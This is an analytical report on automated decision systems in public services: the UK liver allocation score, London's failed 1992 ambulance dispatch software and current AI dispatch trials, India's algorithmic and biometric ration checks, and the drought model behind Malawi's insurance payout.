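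It is harder to show that younger people died as a result. After the scheme began, livers moved from younger to older patients and death rates on the list became similar across age groups, as would be expected if older patients had previously been at a disadvantage. In the simulated year, deaths and removals under the recommended version fell from 28 to 21 among people aged 60 or over, and from eight to seven among those aged 17 to 39. These are small numbers over a short period.

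Death counts also leave out much of the harm. One patient, who had a transplant at 39, told the charities about being unable to do anything but nap on the sofa after two years of waiting. Another, who had a transplant at 27, had planned how to end their life if things got any worse. The score counts only survival, so it gives a year in that condition the same value as a year in good health.

### Would doctors have done better?

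The early fall in deaths is the main evidence that doctors did worse under the old system. However, on the same day in 2018, the score replaced doctors' judgement and a national list replaced local ones. Even a doctor with excellent judgement who picks the sickest of 40 patients at one hospital will miss sicker people elsewhere. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from sharing livers nationally, which would also have been possible with a much simpler score. In simulations by Allen and colleagues, the combined score did better than need alone, but the simulated outcomes were also estimated with survival models.

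The score was already used to allocate livers in 2018–19, but doctors could refuse offers and some livers went by other routes. There were 61 deaths or removals that year, compared with an estimated 49 in a simulation where everyone followed the ranking. Departures from the ranking may not explain all 12 extra cases, because the simulation matched patients to livers only by blood group and weight, and surgeons have many other reasons to refuse an organ.

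Those departures also seem to have protected the group that fared worst under the score. Cancer patients actually received 66 livers, but would have received 26 under the original score alone. PSC Support calls the livers that doctors still allocate locally a lifeline for some of its members, because doctors can use them to help people who would keep waiting under the score. So doctors' decisions may lead to more deaths overall than the score would, yet still be a useful check on its errors.

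Doctors regained control over who received a liver during the first wave of COVID-19. From 27 March to 9 July 2020, centres could give an offered liver to any urgent patient, and surgeons carried out 140 adult elective transplants. This shows that the scheme had a working fallback. It is weak evidence on whether selection by doctors or by the score is better, because the pandemic also changed which operations were possible.

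Staff have also had to catch software errors. On 11 September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes introduced an untested change to the liver scheme, which altered how many patients appeared as named candidates. NHS Blood and Transplant removed the change eight days later and has not linked any deaths to it.

### Urgent cases and appeals

People with sudden liver failure, or whose new liver fails soon after a transplant, can join a super-urgent list if doctors expect them to die within hours or days. They receive offers before the score is used to rank other patients. About 11% of registrations between March 2017 and September 2025 were super-urgent. People whose chronic disease suddenly becomes critical now also have a priority route. Royal Free London, a hospital group, says that 70% of such patients used to die within 28 days.

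Doctors can also appeal for a patient who doesn't meet the normal criteria. A National Appeals Panel has heard these cases since 2011. Each of the seven transplant centres has one vote, except the centre making the appeal, which can't vote. An appeal needs four votes to succeed. In super-urgent cases, the centres must reply within 12 hours. The panel received 149 appeals between 2011 and 2020 and approved 128.

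The panel decides whether someone may join a list and with what urgency, but it doesn't change a patient's score. Patients already on the ordinary list who believe the formula has underestimated their need have had no equivalent route. Cancer patients were in this position from 2018.

### The 2025 review

NHS Blood and Transplant spent much of 2025 on a formal review of the scheme. PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's response to a draft in September, describes several of the recommendations:

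- Need would become the basis of the score, with quality of life and other clinical factors added to UKELD.
- Age would no longer count as an unadjusted variable.
- Patients with certain diagnoses could receive standard extra points.
- Patients would have a way to appeal against their priority, and a tool would let people calculate a score.

Replacing benefit with need may change the ranking less than expected. Predicted survival after a transplant hardly differed between the age groups in the Edinburgh data, so removing it would leave most of the gap between them. How the other half of the formula treats age matters much more. The new score will also need a reliable way to measure quality of life, and validated tools are lacking, according to the review.

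Implementation could be slow. PSC Support says that changes agreed earlier had still not been made after more than five years, and it wants them finished before or alongside the redesign. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the policy in force from 3 October, lists changes to the number of livers a centre can accept at once and to the rules for splitting livers, but none to the score. In November, NHS Blood and Transplant's statisticians were still working out what effect the recommendations would have.

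Manas (2025) announced in the December 2025/January 2026 issue of *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and would move to implementation. Lisa Mumford, who heads the organisation's transplant statistics, will lead that work with Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the 2023 letter.

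## London's automated ambulance dispatch in 1992

In October 1992, the London Ambulance Service gave a computer program most of the work of choosing which ambulance to send to each emergency. The program followed fixed rules and did not use AI. It lost track of more and more ambulances during its first day, and the service gave up full automation on the second. The *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (South West Thames Regional Health Authority, 1993) presents the findings of an inquiry into the failure led by the head of another ambulance service.

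### Dispatch by paper and radio

The service had 305 emergency ambulances for about 6.8 million residents and received 2,000 to 2,500 calls a day. Under the old system, a call taker wrote the details on a form, looked up the address in a map book and put the form on a conveyor belt. A colleague picked out duplicate calls and passed each form to the allocator for one of London's three divisions. The allocator chose an ambulance using an "activation box", a set of forms that recorded where each vehicle was and what it was doing. A dispatcher then telephoned the ambulance station or radioed the crew. The whole process was supposed to take no more than three minutes.

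Manual dispatch was slow at busy times, and staff had to recognise duplicate calls from memory. The health secretary, Virginia Bottomley, told Parliament that ambulances reached 64% of London's calls within 14 minutes, compared with 92% in the West Midlands and 97% in Greater Manchester, according to Hansard (1992), the official record of debates. Everyone who spoke to the inquiry wanted better technology.

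### How the program chose an ambulance

The program needed data on each ambulance's position and availability. A tracking system reported the positions, and crews reported each stage of a job by pressing buttons on a terminal in the vehicle. For each call, the program proposed the nearest ambulance that its records showed as available. If that ambulance was within 11 minutes of the patient, the call taker could send it. The remaining calls went to a human allocator. Managers hoped to get ambulances moving within a minute in simple cases. No other emergency service in the UK had tried to automate so much.

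Sending the nearest free ambulance depends on accurate records of where ambulances are and which are free. These records were often wrong during the nine months in which the service introduced parts of the system. An error in a formula made the software miss every 53rd vehicle. Radio signals failed in some places, and the channels became overloaded when crews changed shifts. Crews sometimes took a different ambulance from the one the program had chosen. Staff still had printed call details and activation boxes, which let them correct the records by hand and override bad proposals.

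Managers had originally set a deadline of January 1992 and told suppliers who questioned it that it was not negotiable. By October nobody had tested the complete system under a full load. It still had 81 known faults, two of them classed as severely disruptive.

### How the errors fed on themselves

Full automation began at 7 a.m. on Monday 26 October. There were few calls at first, and staff could cope with the errors. As calls increased, more of the program's records became wrong, with several effects:

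- The program sent two ambulances to one patient, or sent a distant ambulance because it didn't know that a nearer one was free. This left fewer ambulances for the next call.
- If a crew's status reports didn't arrive in the expected order, the program put a call that already had an ambulance back on the waiting list.
- It also generated an exception message, which asked staff to sort out the discrepancy. Messages that nobody dealt with generated more messages. The growing lists slowed the system, and older entries scrolled off the top of the screen.
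- Patients who were still waiting rang again. The average time before anyone answered a call peaked at about 10 minutes.
- Crews became frustrated, which may have led more of them to press the buttons in the wrong order or take a different vehicle. The program's records then became even less accurate.

Two attempts to relieve the pressure probably made things worse. Managers told staff to keep voice contact to a minimum, which let more of the program's messages reach crews, but nobody then corrected the messages that were wrong. At one point staff cleared the whole queue of exception messages to speed up the computer, which probably left more patients without an ambulance.

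Unlike a dose of medicine, an ambulance can be used again, so sending one on a wasted journey makes it unavailable for the next patient. Misallocation therefore created a shortage, and the program took longer to search for an ambulance when the free ones were further away.

A simple example with invented numbers shows why load matters so much. Suppose staff can clear 60 exception messages an hour, and every two messages left over at the end of an hour generate one more in the next. A normal hour brings 50 new messages and a busy hour brings 70. The table shows how many are left at the end of each hour:

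| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Hour 5 | Hour 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One busy hour, then normal | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two busy hours, then normal | 10 | 25 | 28 | 31 | 37 | 45 |

In a normal hour, staff have time for ten extra messages. A queue of ten generates only five more, so they catch up, but a queue of 25 generates 12 or 13, so it keeps growing even after calls return to normal. In this example, any queue above 20 will keep growing. London's position was worse because the slow computer also reduced the number of messages staff could clear.

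Demand during the failure seems to have been close to normal. Tech Monitor reported 600 extra calls, and Bottomley told MPs of a dramatic increase. The inquiry found that the service carried fewer emergency patients on each of the two days than the October average. After adjusting for the unusual number of repeat calls, it put calls at 6% above average. In February 1993 Bottomley told Parliament that her explanation had not been strictly accurate (Hansard, 1993).

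The inquiry concluded that the computer had done what its designers intended on 26 and 27 October, and so had not failed in a technical sense. The investigators believed that most of the bad allocations came from incorrect data on the ambulances' positions and statuses, although the software that chose the ambulances also had errors.

### Returning to manual work

The service went back to its earlier, partly manual method on the afternoon of 27 October, about a day and a half after full automation began. Call takers still used the computer to record calls and find addresses, and it then printed the details. Staff contacted the station nearest the patient to identify the best ambulance and sent the instruction by computer. They could use the radio to clear up misunderstandings. The service also added call takers to each shift.

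Staff had used this method until the previous weekend and were unlikely to have forgotten it, but on 26 October they had no separate record of where the ambulances were. Managers had removed the paper records and activation boxes, which would have let an allocator check a doubtful proposal or take over from the program. They had also moved allocators away from the radio operators, who could have asked crews for their locations. And they had merged the three divisions into one, so allocators had to cover the whole of London instead of an area they knew. Call takers formally accepted each proposal before it took effect, but they had little information for deciding whether to reject it.

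The computer did fail technically on 4 November, but this caused much less disruption. Three weeks earlier, a programmer had accidentally left in code that used up a little memory each time the system sent an ambulance. Shortly after 2 a.m. the memory ran out and the system locked up. The backup server didn't take over because nobody had set it up to work with the printers. Staff listened to recordings of the calls to check that they had not lost any, then switched to paper, telephone and radio. It helped that this was a quiet time of night and that staff had a working method to return to.

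By February 1993, staff were answering emergency calls in six seconds on average. Bottomley said that response times had improved by about 16% from their worst point the previous summer but were still much slower than in other cities. The extra call takers must account for some of the improvement.

The service has since prepared more carefully for failures. London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) describes several layers of contingency plans for computer failures and other emergencies. A witness at an inquest into a death during that outage said staff often practised using the paper system, according to Westminster Extra's *Man dies after ambulance service computer crashes on New Year's Eve*.

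### Did anyone die because of it?

MPs were already talking about deaths on 28 October. Malcolm Wicks, who had heard from ambulance staff in Croydon, described a woman who had a heart attack, waited 45 minutes for an ambulance and died after her husband drove her to hospital. The National Union of Public Employees said that the untested computer had directly led to patients dying, and a figure of 20 deaths was widely publicised. Some of the cases MPs raised predated full automation, such as that of an 18-year-old who died of an asthma attack in July when the ambulance crew could not find the address.

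The inquiry said that coroners had considered 26 cases since November 1991 and had not blamed the service for any of the deaths. It asked news organisations that had reported deaths to make this clear. The 26 cases were not all about the two-day failure, because the count began almost a year before it. The Independent reported that the service had given evidence at more than 20 coroners' courts since the breakdown, but it may have been describing many of the same cases with the wrong starting date.

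Some sources still repeat the claim that the 1992 crash caused deaths, although no coroner has supported it. HMP Global Learning Network's *Computer Crashes Send London Rescuers Back to Pen and Paper* says that the crash "resulted in the deaths of up to 20 people", and a Middlesex University list of software failures gives its effect as "Loss of life".

People may still have died because of the delays, despite the coroners' findings. At the inquest after the 2017 outage, the court heard that resuscitation succeeds for only 9% of people whose hearts stop on London's streets. If a breakdown delayed ambulances to 100 such patients and halved their chance of survival to 4.5%, four or five more of them would die on average. But each of the 100 would probably have died even with a fast ambulance, so a coroner who considers one patient at a time may never attribute a death to the delay.

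Estimating the deaths in 1992 would require knowing how many patients had late ambulances, how long they waited and how ill they were. The inquiry reports only that the proportion of calls reached within 15 minutes was considerably below the October average. The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss* says that some ambulances took several hours. With delays like these in a city the size of London, it seems fairly likely that somebody died who would otherwise have lived, but there is no good basis for the figure of 20.

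### AI in dispatch today

The inquiry still thought that London should automate dispatch, but in stages. The program would first make suggestions to human allocators, and call takers could send ambulances on its advice only once everyone had full confidence in it. Most recent uses of AI in dispatch give it a more limited role than London's program had.

In the United States, many emergency call centres are using AI first for clerical work. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of centres are using, testing or evaluating AI, and that the 740 staff surveyed thought it should start with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. Among centres that already use AI, 10% are piloting automated triage or virtual assistants, according to Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response*. Ramos, in *Governing AI in emergency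 communications*, explains that in police dispatch a person still decides how urgent a call is and sends the officer. Seattle's fire department used AI to analyse medical calls for more than two years without telling the public, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026).

United Hatzalah, a volunteer ambulance organisation in Israel, uses AI to forecast where calls will come from in the next 10 to 30 minutes and decide where ambulances should wait. In i24NEWS's *United Hatzalah deploys AI-powered ambulance network to predict medical emergencies*, one of the organisation's vice presidents says the forecasts are about 90% accurate. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the areas, because a forecast that somebody in a large district will call within half an hour would usually be right.

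The best evidence on ranking patients comes from a randomised trial in two Swedish regions between 2021 and 2024. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which covered patients whom nurses had judged to need an ambulance, but not urgently. When an ambulance became free and at least two of these patients were waiting, the dispatcher selected them on a screen. In half the cases, chosen at random, the screen then showed which patient a machine-learning model rated most at risk. The dispatcher talked to the nurses and decided which patient to send the ambulance to.

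The researchers counted a decision as correct if the ambulance went to the patient who turned out to have the worst vital signs, such as pulse and breathing, or if the patients tied:

| How the patient was chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| At random (simulated) | 55.7% |
| Dispatcher without the model | 62.5% |
| Dispatcher with the model | 68.3% |
| Always following the model (estimated) | 72.2% |

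The model nearly doubled the dispatchers' advantage over chance. It also seems to have saved time, since the median delay between comparing the patients and sending the ambulance fell from 202 seconds to 96. But the result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). The trial stopped at 1,245 comparisons instead of the planned 1,500, and the researchers say that a different random seed for filling in missing vital signs could mean the result is no longer significant. The trial also wasn't designed to show whether the model prevented deaths.

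Dispatchers chose the model's patient 80.9% of the time. The last row suggests they would have done better by this measure if they had overridden the model less, although nurses may have had good reasons that don't show in vital signs. Spangler and colleagues also cite an earlier randomised trial of an AI alert for cardiac arrest, which found no effect. Its researchers thought this was because staff didn't act on the alerts.

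The Swedish model avoids London's main problem in 1992 because it compares patients and doesn't need the ambulances' locations. Dispatchers left out cases where location would affect the decision. If the model stopped working, dispatchers would still have the list of patients and could ask the nurses.

Fixed rules for ranking calls can be dangerous even without AI. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Miles Robinson* (2025), a coroner warned about rigid call categories in the UK. Someone alone with a heart attack may go into cardiac arrest after the call ends and be unable to ring back to report it.

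## Algorithms and identity checks in India's food rations

India's Public Distribution System supplies cheap grain to about 800 million people through local ration shops. A family needs a ration card to buy it, and state governments decide which families qualify. Over the past decade many states have given part of that work to software that checks customers' identities or searches government records for signs that a family is too well off.

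Most cards entitle a family to 5 kg of grain per person each month, and the poorest households can get 35 kg. *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana*, an investigation published by the Pulitzer Center (2024), reports that a card let Bismillah Bee, a garlic peeler in Hyderabad, and her husband buy up to 12 kg of rice a month at one rupee a kilogram, compared with about 40 rupees in the market. Without a card, the same rice would cost them about 470 rupees more. Another woman in the city, Maher Bee, pays 10 rupees a kilogram instead of three for rice that dealers have diverted from the ration system. So a family without a card may still get grain if it can afford the higher price.

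### How Telangana's system matches people

The southern state of Telangana uses a system called Samagra Vedika, which the police first used in 2016 to profile people of interest. The state tried it on food rations the same year and had extended it to most welfare schemes by 2018. The state uses it to search records from as many as 30 government databases for facts that disqualify a household, whereas programs elsewhere rank households by how poor they are likely to be. A family can't have a ration card if it owns a four-wheeled vehicle or a business, if a member has a regular job, or if its yearly income is above 150,000 rupees in the countryside or 200,000 in a city.

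The databases share no reliable number, and clerks spell the same name in different ways. A program that looked only for exact matches would treat "N Radha Murali Krishna" and "N Radha Muralee Krishna" as two people. Samagra Vedika therefore uses entity resolution, a method for deciding which records probably refer to the same person. According to a technical explainer by Amnesty International, the software usually starts by cleaning the records and discarding pairs that clearly don't match, which avoids billions of comparisons. It then scores how similar the remaining pairs are, and a machine-learning model predicts whether each pair refers to one person. Finally, it groups the matching records into a profile. If the profile breaks one of the eligibility rules, the system marks the family as ineligible.

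Bismillah Bee's husband, Syed Ali, pulled a rickshaw. The system matched him with Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car. Approximate matching is designed to ignore small differences between names, so it can correctly link Murali to Muralee, but it can also link two strangers whose names differ only by a middle name.

The couple had lost their card in 2016. Officials took four years to process their application for a new one and rejected it in 2021 because of the car, while Syed Ali was dying of cancer. A local charity helped Bee trace the registration number to the real owner. Officials accepted that the match was wrong, then refused her again because they said the family's income was too high. The investigation found that this was also untrue. She was still waiting in January 2024.

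### How a small error rate excludes thousands

Someone has to choose how similar two records must be before the software counts them as a match. A looser threshold finds more of the people who really own cars, but it also attaches cars to more people who don't. Suppose that 5 million families hold cards and 100,000 of them own a car. The figures in this table are invented, but they show how the two errors move together:

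| Threshold | Car owners found | Eligible families wrongly flagged | Proportion of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (0.1% false matches) | 60,000 | 4,900 | 8% |
| Middle (1%) | 90,000 | 49,000 | 35% |
| Loose (5%) | 98,000 | 245,000 | 71% |

At the middle setting, the software correctly classifies 99% of families without a car, but more than a third of the families it flags have no car, because families without a car far outnumber car owners. The loose setting finds 8,000 more car owners and excludes another 196,000 eligible families.

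Car ownership is also only one of the tests. If a family goes through four independent checks, such as for vehicles, property, jobs and businesses, and each has a 1% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%. That would be about 190,000 of the 4.9 million families.

Designers often choose the threshold by giving each kind of error a weight and minimising the weighted total. If wrongly excluding a family counts the same as wrongly including one, the strict setting is best, with 44,900 errors compared with 59,000 and 247,000 for the other two. But if the government counts only the money it spends on car owners, the loose setting is best. Amnesty International argues that governments have an incentive to favour looser settings, since they need to find enough fraud to justify paying for the software.

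Nobody outside the government and its supplier, Posidex Technologies, knows which threshold Telangana chose. The state refused to release the source code, saying the company had rights over it. Amnesty International spent a year trying to test Posidex's general matching product with made-up records, but couldn't afford access.

### Two million families and one court order

Between 2014 and 2019 Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards and rejected 142,086 new applications, without notifying the families. Samagra Vedika can't have caused all of this, because the state didn't begin using it for rations until 2016. The Caravan reports that the government told the state's High Court in June 2020 that most of the cancelled cards were "bogus" or "duplicate". It had found them by adding Aadhaar numbers to its ration database. Aadhaar, India's national identity scheme, links a 12-digit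 number to a person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. Some of these families may have had two cards or moved away. Telangana had also more than doubled the income limits for a card, so it was adding some families while removing others.

Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in the state's technology department, defended the software by saying that in-person checks had depended on officials' discretion, were opaque and led to corruption. He said that departments had tested the system on samples and found it very accurate. The government has also said that the system links a vehicle or house to the wrong person in fewer than 5% of cases. It says it has corrected most of those errors.

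The activist S. Q. Masood challenged the cancellations in court, but the High Court dismissed his petition because the pandemic lockdown had ended. In the Supreme Court of India's *S Q Masood versus State of Telangana* (2022), two judges ordered the state to check all the cancelled cards through field visits and to consider any complaint from a cardholder without undue delay. According to The News Minute, the judges noted that the state had used 17 criteria and said the state should have been more cautious. The order gives the number of cancelled cards as 1.9 million, while Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court seeks report from Telangana Chief Secretary* gives nearly 2.2 million.

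By July 2022, 491,899 families had applied for a re-check. Officials had dealt with 205,734 of these and approved 15,471, or 7.5%. The Pulitzer Center's investigation cites this as evidence that the error rate is well above the 5% the state claims, but the 7.5% covers only families who applied, and they were probably more likely than others to be eligible. If officials approved the remaining applications at the same rate, about 37,000 families in total would get their cards back, or 2% of all cancellations.

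The true number of mistakes could be much higher. Some families won't have heard about the re-check, and the officials who rejected the other 92.5% may have made the same mistake as those who turned Bismillah Bee away after she proved her case. It is also unclear how many of the 15,471 lost their cards because of a false match, a failed Aadhaar check or a clerk's error. The evidence supports at least several thousand wrongful exclusions, each affecting a whole family, but it doesn't give an error rate for the algorithm.

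### Fingerprint checks in Jharkhand

The effect of Aadhaar checks is better documented in Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, where the government required people to scan a fingerprint each time they collected rations. The scan confirms a customer's identity but does not measure how poor the family is. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) reports a randomised trial of the change. Of 132 blocks (subdivisions of districts), 87 introduced the checks first. The other 45 introduced them in May 2017, after the researchers had surveyed families in both groups.

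The main purpose of the fingerprint checks was to reduce leakage, the gap between the grain the government sends to dealers and the grain families receive. Leakage was about 20% in the blocks without the checks and no lower in the blocks with them. The checks made it harder for legitimate families to get their food, especially those who had not linked their cards to Aadhaar. In a September 2020 critique, the economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors say these findings confirmed their survey of 890 households, which had found "pain without gain".

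The checks failed to reduce leakage because dealers stole more often by giving real customers less than their full ration than through impersonation. At most 3% of ration cards were fake. A real customer could scan her finger correctly and still go home with 4 kg instead of 5.

In July 2017 the state also began to use the digital records for reconciliation. If the records showed that a dealer had grain left over, the government subtracted that amount from his next delivery. By then the average dealer in the first group of blocks had about 7,700 kg of undistributed grain on record, roughly a month's supply. But many dealers had already sold some or all of it, so when the delivery didn't come, they had little to give out. In the first month, 1.6 million more people than usual in those blocks, or 13% of all beneficiaries, received nothing. Over four months, families lost 49 kg of rations for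 every 100 kg that the state held back. Complaints from dealers and families led the government to suspend the policy for almost a year.

Reconciliation also removed an informal safeguard. Drèze et al. give the example of a widow whose fingerprints are too worn for the scanner to read. Her dealer used to give her rice anyway, since it cost him nothing. Under reconciliation, any rice he gave her without a scan would come out of his next delivery.

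The two groups disagree about the benefits. Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that corruption fell, but that between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reforms. Drèze et al. reply that the state had only recovered some of the grain that dealers had stolen earlier, and that the improvement mostly disappeared within three months. The evidence is stronger for the harm than for the benefit, because the fall in leakage comes from comparing periods before and after reconciliation, not from the randomised part of the study. Muralidharan and colleagues also suggest that reconciliation would have worked if dealers had started with a clean slate. That is plausible, because there was less disruption in the blocks where unsold grain had built up for only two months, but nobody has tested it.

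### The disputed starvation deaths

Jharkhand also cancelled the cards of families who had not linked them to Aadhaar, under a fixed rule that involved no AI. The government called the cards fake and gave totals for the cancellations ranging from 300,000 to 1.16 million. Muralidharan and colleagues found that 6% of cards in their ten study districts disappeared between October 2016 and May 2018. Most belonged to real households, which tended to be poorer and less educated than others.

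Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl in Simdega district, belonged to one of these families. Her father was too ill to work, and her mother and sister earned 80 to 90 rupees a week by cutting grass, according to Scroll.in. That would buy about 3 kg of grain for the whole family at 30 rupees a kilogram, roughly the price later paid in villages in Andhra Pradesh. Santoshi's free school meals stopped for a holiday in September 2017. Her mother said the girl ate almost nothing for eight days and died on 28 September asking for rice.

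The government accepts part of this account. Jharkhand's food minister told reporters that officials had deleted the family's card on 22 July and that the family had been refused rations, according to Newslaundry's *Jharkhand minister admits Simdega girl's death 'a big failure of the government'* (2017). Campaigners say the dealer had been refusing them for about six months, starting well before the deletion. But district officials said Santoshi died of malaria. Their evidence included a video in which neighbours and a doctor said so, according to The Caravan's *Despite the constitution of a panel to probe deaths, Jharkhand's hunger crisis*. The video didn't include an interview with her mother. Campaigners replied that no doctor's report had shown malaria.

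Other families reported similar deaths. The Right to Food Campaign counted at least 15 hunger deaths in Jharkhand in the year after Santoshi's and said that Aadhaar problems played a role in ten of them (*Starvation and Malnutrition in Jharkhand*, Countercurrents, 2018). Five of the 15 families had no ration card, and five had repeated trouble with fingerprint checks. The economist Reetika Khera counted at least 25 deaths between 2015 and 2018 of people who couldn't get rations because of Aadhaar, according to BloombergQuint's *Aadhaar Judgment*. The two counts may overlap, and there are no official figures to compare them with.

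The authorities have usually blamed these deaths on disease. Santoshi's mother said in a petition to the Supreme Court that state governments attributed them to malaria, diarrhoea or anything except a lack of food, Business Insider India reports. Campaigners accept that many of the people who died were also ill, according to Counterview (2018).

A badly nourished child is more likely to die of an infection, so illness and hunger can both contribute to the same death. *Acute Hunger & Starvation in India* cites a 1995 estimate that malnutrition was an underlying cause of 65% of child deaths in the country. A positive malaria test would not have ruled out hunger in Santoshi's case. Lack of food probably at least contributed to her death, but the public evidence can't show whether she would have survived with a working card.

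A prompt investigation could make such cases much clearer. Doctors could test for malaria and record the person's weight, and an investigator could check how much food was in the house. If there was no medical examination, a verbal autopsy, which is a structured interview with relatives about the symptoms before a death, can help. India's official guidance on reviewing child deaths (NHSRC, 2021) includes forms for this and for a "social autopsy". A verbal autopsy system costs only about $12 per death in rural India, according to *How Much Does a Verbal Autopsy Based Mortality Surveillance System Cost* (Joshi, Praveen and colleagues, 2015). A larger obstacle is that officials and campaigners often disagree about what counts as starvation. Jan Swasthya Abhiyan complains in its *Guidelines for Investigating Suspected Starvation Deaths* that the government has been reluctant to define it. Jharkhand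 later adopted a protocol that requires a quick investigation and a medical check of the surviving family within 24 hours.

As with London's late ambulances, investigating deaths one at a time could miss most of the harm. If the 1.6 million people who went without rations in July 2017 normally died at a rate of six per 1,000 a year, about 800 of them would have died that month anyway. If missing a month's grain raised the death rate by 5%, there would be 40 more deaths, which would show up only in a comparison of death rates. Jharkhand's trial was unusually well suited to such a comparison because the blocks that got fingerprint checks first were chosen at random, but the study measured rations, not deaths.

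### Face recognition for mothers and small children

India has since extended identity checks to some of the people most at risk from missing food. In July 2025 the central government made face recognition compulsory for the take-home rations that village childcare centres, called anganwadis, give to pregnant women, breastfeeding mothers and children under three. A worker photographs the woman with a phone, and software compares the picture with one on record. Workers have complained of weak signals, old phones and families who can't complete the Aadhaar registration because they have changed their phone number.

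It is unclear how many women go home without food as a result. The harm depends on whether the failures are spread out or keep affecting the same people. If every woman had a 2% chance of failing the identity check each month, about a fifth would miss at least one ration in a year, but few would miss several. If the same 2% of women failed every time, they would get nothing all year. The second pattern is more dangerous, and it is more likely when the checks fail because a village has no signal.

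These rations can also be a household's last source of food. After Santoshi's family lost its ration card, they sometimes ate the take-home rations meant for her one-year-old brother.

### Would local officials have done better?

In both states, home visits could have caught the errors. Bismillah Bee shares a three-room house with 12 relatives and says no official ever came to see it. Visiting every family in Telangana before cancelling its card would have been a large but feasible task. If an official can make ten visits a day for 250 days a year, 1.9 million visits would take 760 officials one year, or about 130 officials six years.

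In Simdega, there were few cases to correct. Santoshi's ration dealer served about 700 households, and only ten had lost their cards for lack of an Aadhaar link. Activists raised the cancellations at a public hearing on 21 August and sent the district a written complaint on 1 September, with a copy of her mother's Aadhaar card. The new card arrived two weeks after Santoshi died. Officials said it was delayed because the online portal was down. Local people had found the error in time, but there was no working manual procedure for giving the family grain while the computer system was unavailable.

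The older, manual system often worked badly. In the early 2000s, 80% to 85% of Jharkhand's subsidised grain never reached the families it was meant for. Measures such as computerising records and telling people what they were entitled to had cut that share to about 20% before fingerprint checks began.

Ordinary administration still makes large mistakes. LibTech India's *Assessing AAY Scheme Exclusions Among Tribal Households in Andhra Pradesh* (2024) examined 1,427 households from especially vulnerable tribes, who should have had priority for the 35 kg card, and found that 695 of them (49%) had the standard card instead. Those households lost an average of 19 kg of grain a month. The villages were not a random sample. Many officials didn't know the rules, and they had no power to issue the better card. Some had mistakenly given it to other tribal families who share surnames with the vulnerable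 tribes, and those families got more food because nobody was using the names to look for fraud.

The best arrangement was probably the one the Supreme Court asked for, in which software picks out doubtful cases and a person visits before anyone loses a ration card. Telangana had something close to this on paper, since officials were supposed to verify applications in person and could overrule Samagra Vedika if they gave reasons and evidence. But they did not have to explain agreeing with the system, so an official who overruled it to help a family took on extra work, and a personal risk if the family turned out to own a car.

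People often defer to computers, but several of these officials gave The Reporters' Collective another reason for following the algorithm: "people lie and hide their wealth". An official who believes this won't take a poor-looking house as evidence that the database is wrong to list a car. The suspicion can be badly wrong. In the northern state of Haryana, which uses a similar system for old-age pensions, the chief minister admitted that 44,050 of the 63,353 pensioners the system had removed were eligible.

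## The drought model that missed Malawi's 2016 food crisis

In 2015 the government of Malawi bought drought insurance to help pay for food aid. Whether the policy paid out depended on a computer model. After the rains failed that season, the model estimated that the drought had affected 20,594 people, but a national assessment found that about 6.5 million needed food aid. The model was a chain of fixed calculations and did not use AI.

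### Insurance that pays on an index

Parametric insurance pays when an index, such as a measure of rainfall, crosses a threshold that both sides agreed in advance. It pays faster than most insurance because nobody has to assess the damage first, which matters when families are running out of food. The drawback is basis risk, the risk that the index doesn't match the real loss. A country can receive nothing after a disastrous harvest, or millions after a good one.

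Malawi had already had this problem with an earlier scheme supported by the World Bank and British aid. According to *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a report for the charity ActionAid, that scheme used an average drought index for the whole country. Whenever one region had a drought, enough rain fell elsewhere to keep the average from crossing the threshold, so the scheme paid nothing in four years.

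The 2015 policy came from African Risk Capacity, an agency that the African Union set up in 2012, and its insurance company. Malawi paid a premium of $4.7 million. It would receive money if the model put the cost of helping people through a drought above $58.58 million. Reeves calculates that the payout was about 27% of the excess, up to a maximum of $30 million:

payout = 0.27 × (modelled cost − $58.58 million)

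Under the government's plan, the money would arrive in May 2016 and food distribution would start by August.

### From rainfall to people affected

The model, Africa RiskView, starts with satellite estimates of rainfall in each ten-day period. It assumes that farmers sow their maize once 20 mm falls in one of these periods, even if a dry spell follows immediately. It compares the water available to the crop with the amount it needs at each stage of growth, and carries up to 50 mm of spare rain over to the next period. The result is the water requirement satisfaction index, the percentage of the crop's water needs met over the season.

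Next, the model picks out districts where the index is lower than normal. It estimates how many people there the drought has affected, using fixed data on their vulnerability, and converts that number into a cost. The threshold in Malawi's policy corresponded to 1.39 million affected people, at about $42 each.

The type of maize matters because it determines which weeks of rain the model counts. This simplified example uses invented weather and real policy terms. Maize needs 40 mm of rain in every ten-day period, and surplus rain does not carry over to the next. Every period brings 40 mm except the fifth, sixth and seventh, which bring 10 mm each. The model counts a drought if rainfall meets less than 80% of the crop's needs over the season. The area has 2 million vulnerable people.

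| | 90-day maize | 120-day maize |
|---|---|---|
| Water needed | 9 × 40 = 360 mm | 12 × 40 = 480 mm |
| Water received | 270 mm | 390 mm |
| Proportion of need met | 75% | 81% |
| People counted as affected | 2 million | 0 |
| Modelled cost | $84 million | $0 |
| Payout | $6.9 million | $0 |

The rain is the same in both columns. The slower-growing maize has three more wet periods after the dry spell, which raise the index just enough to cancel the payout.

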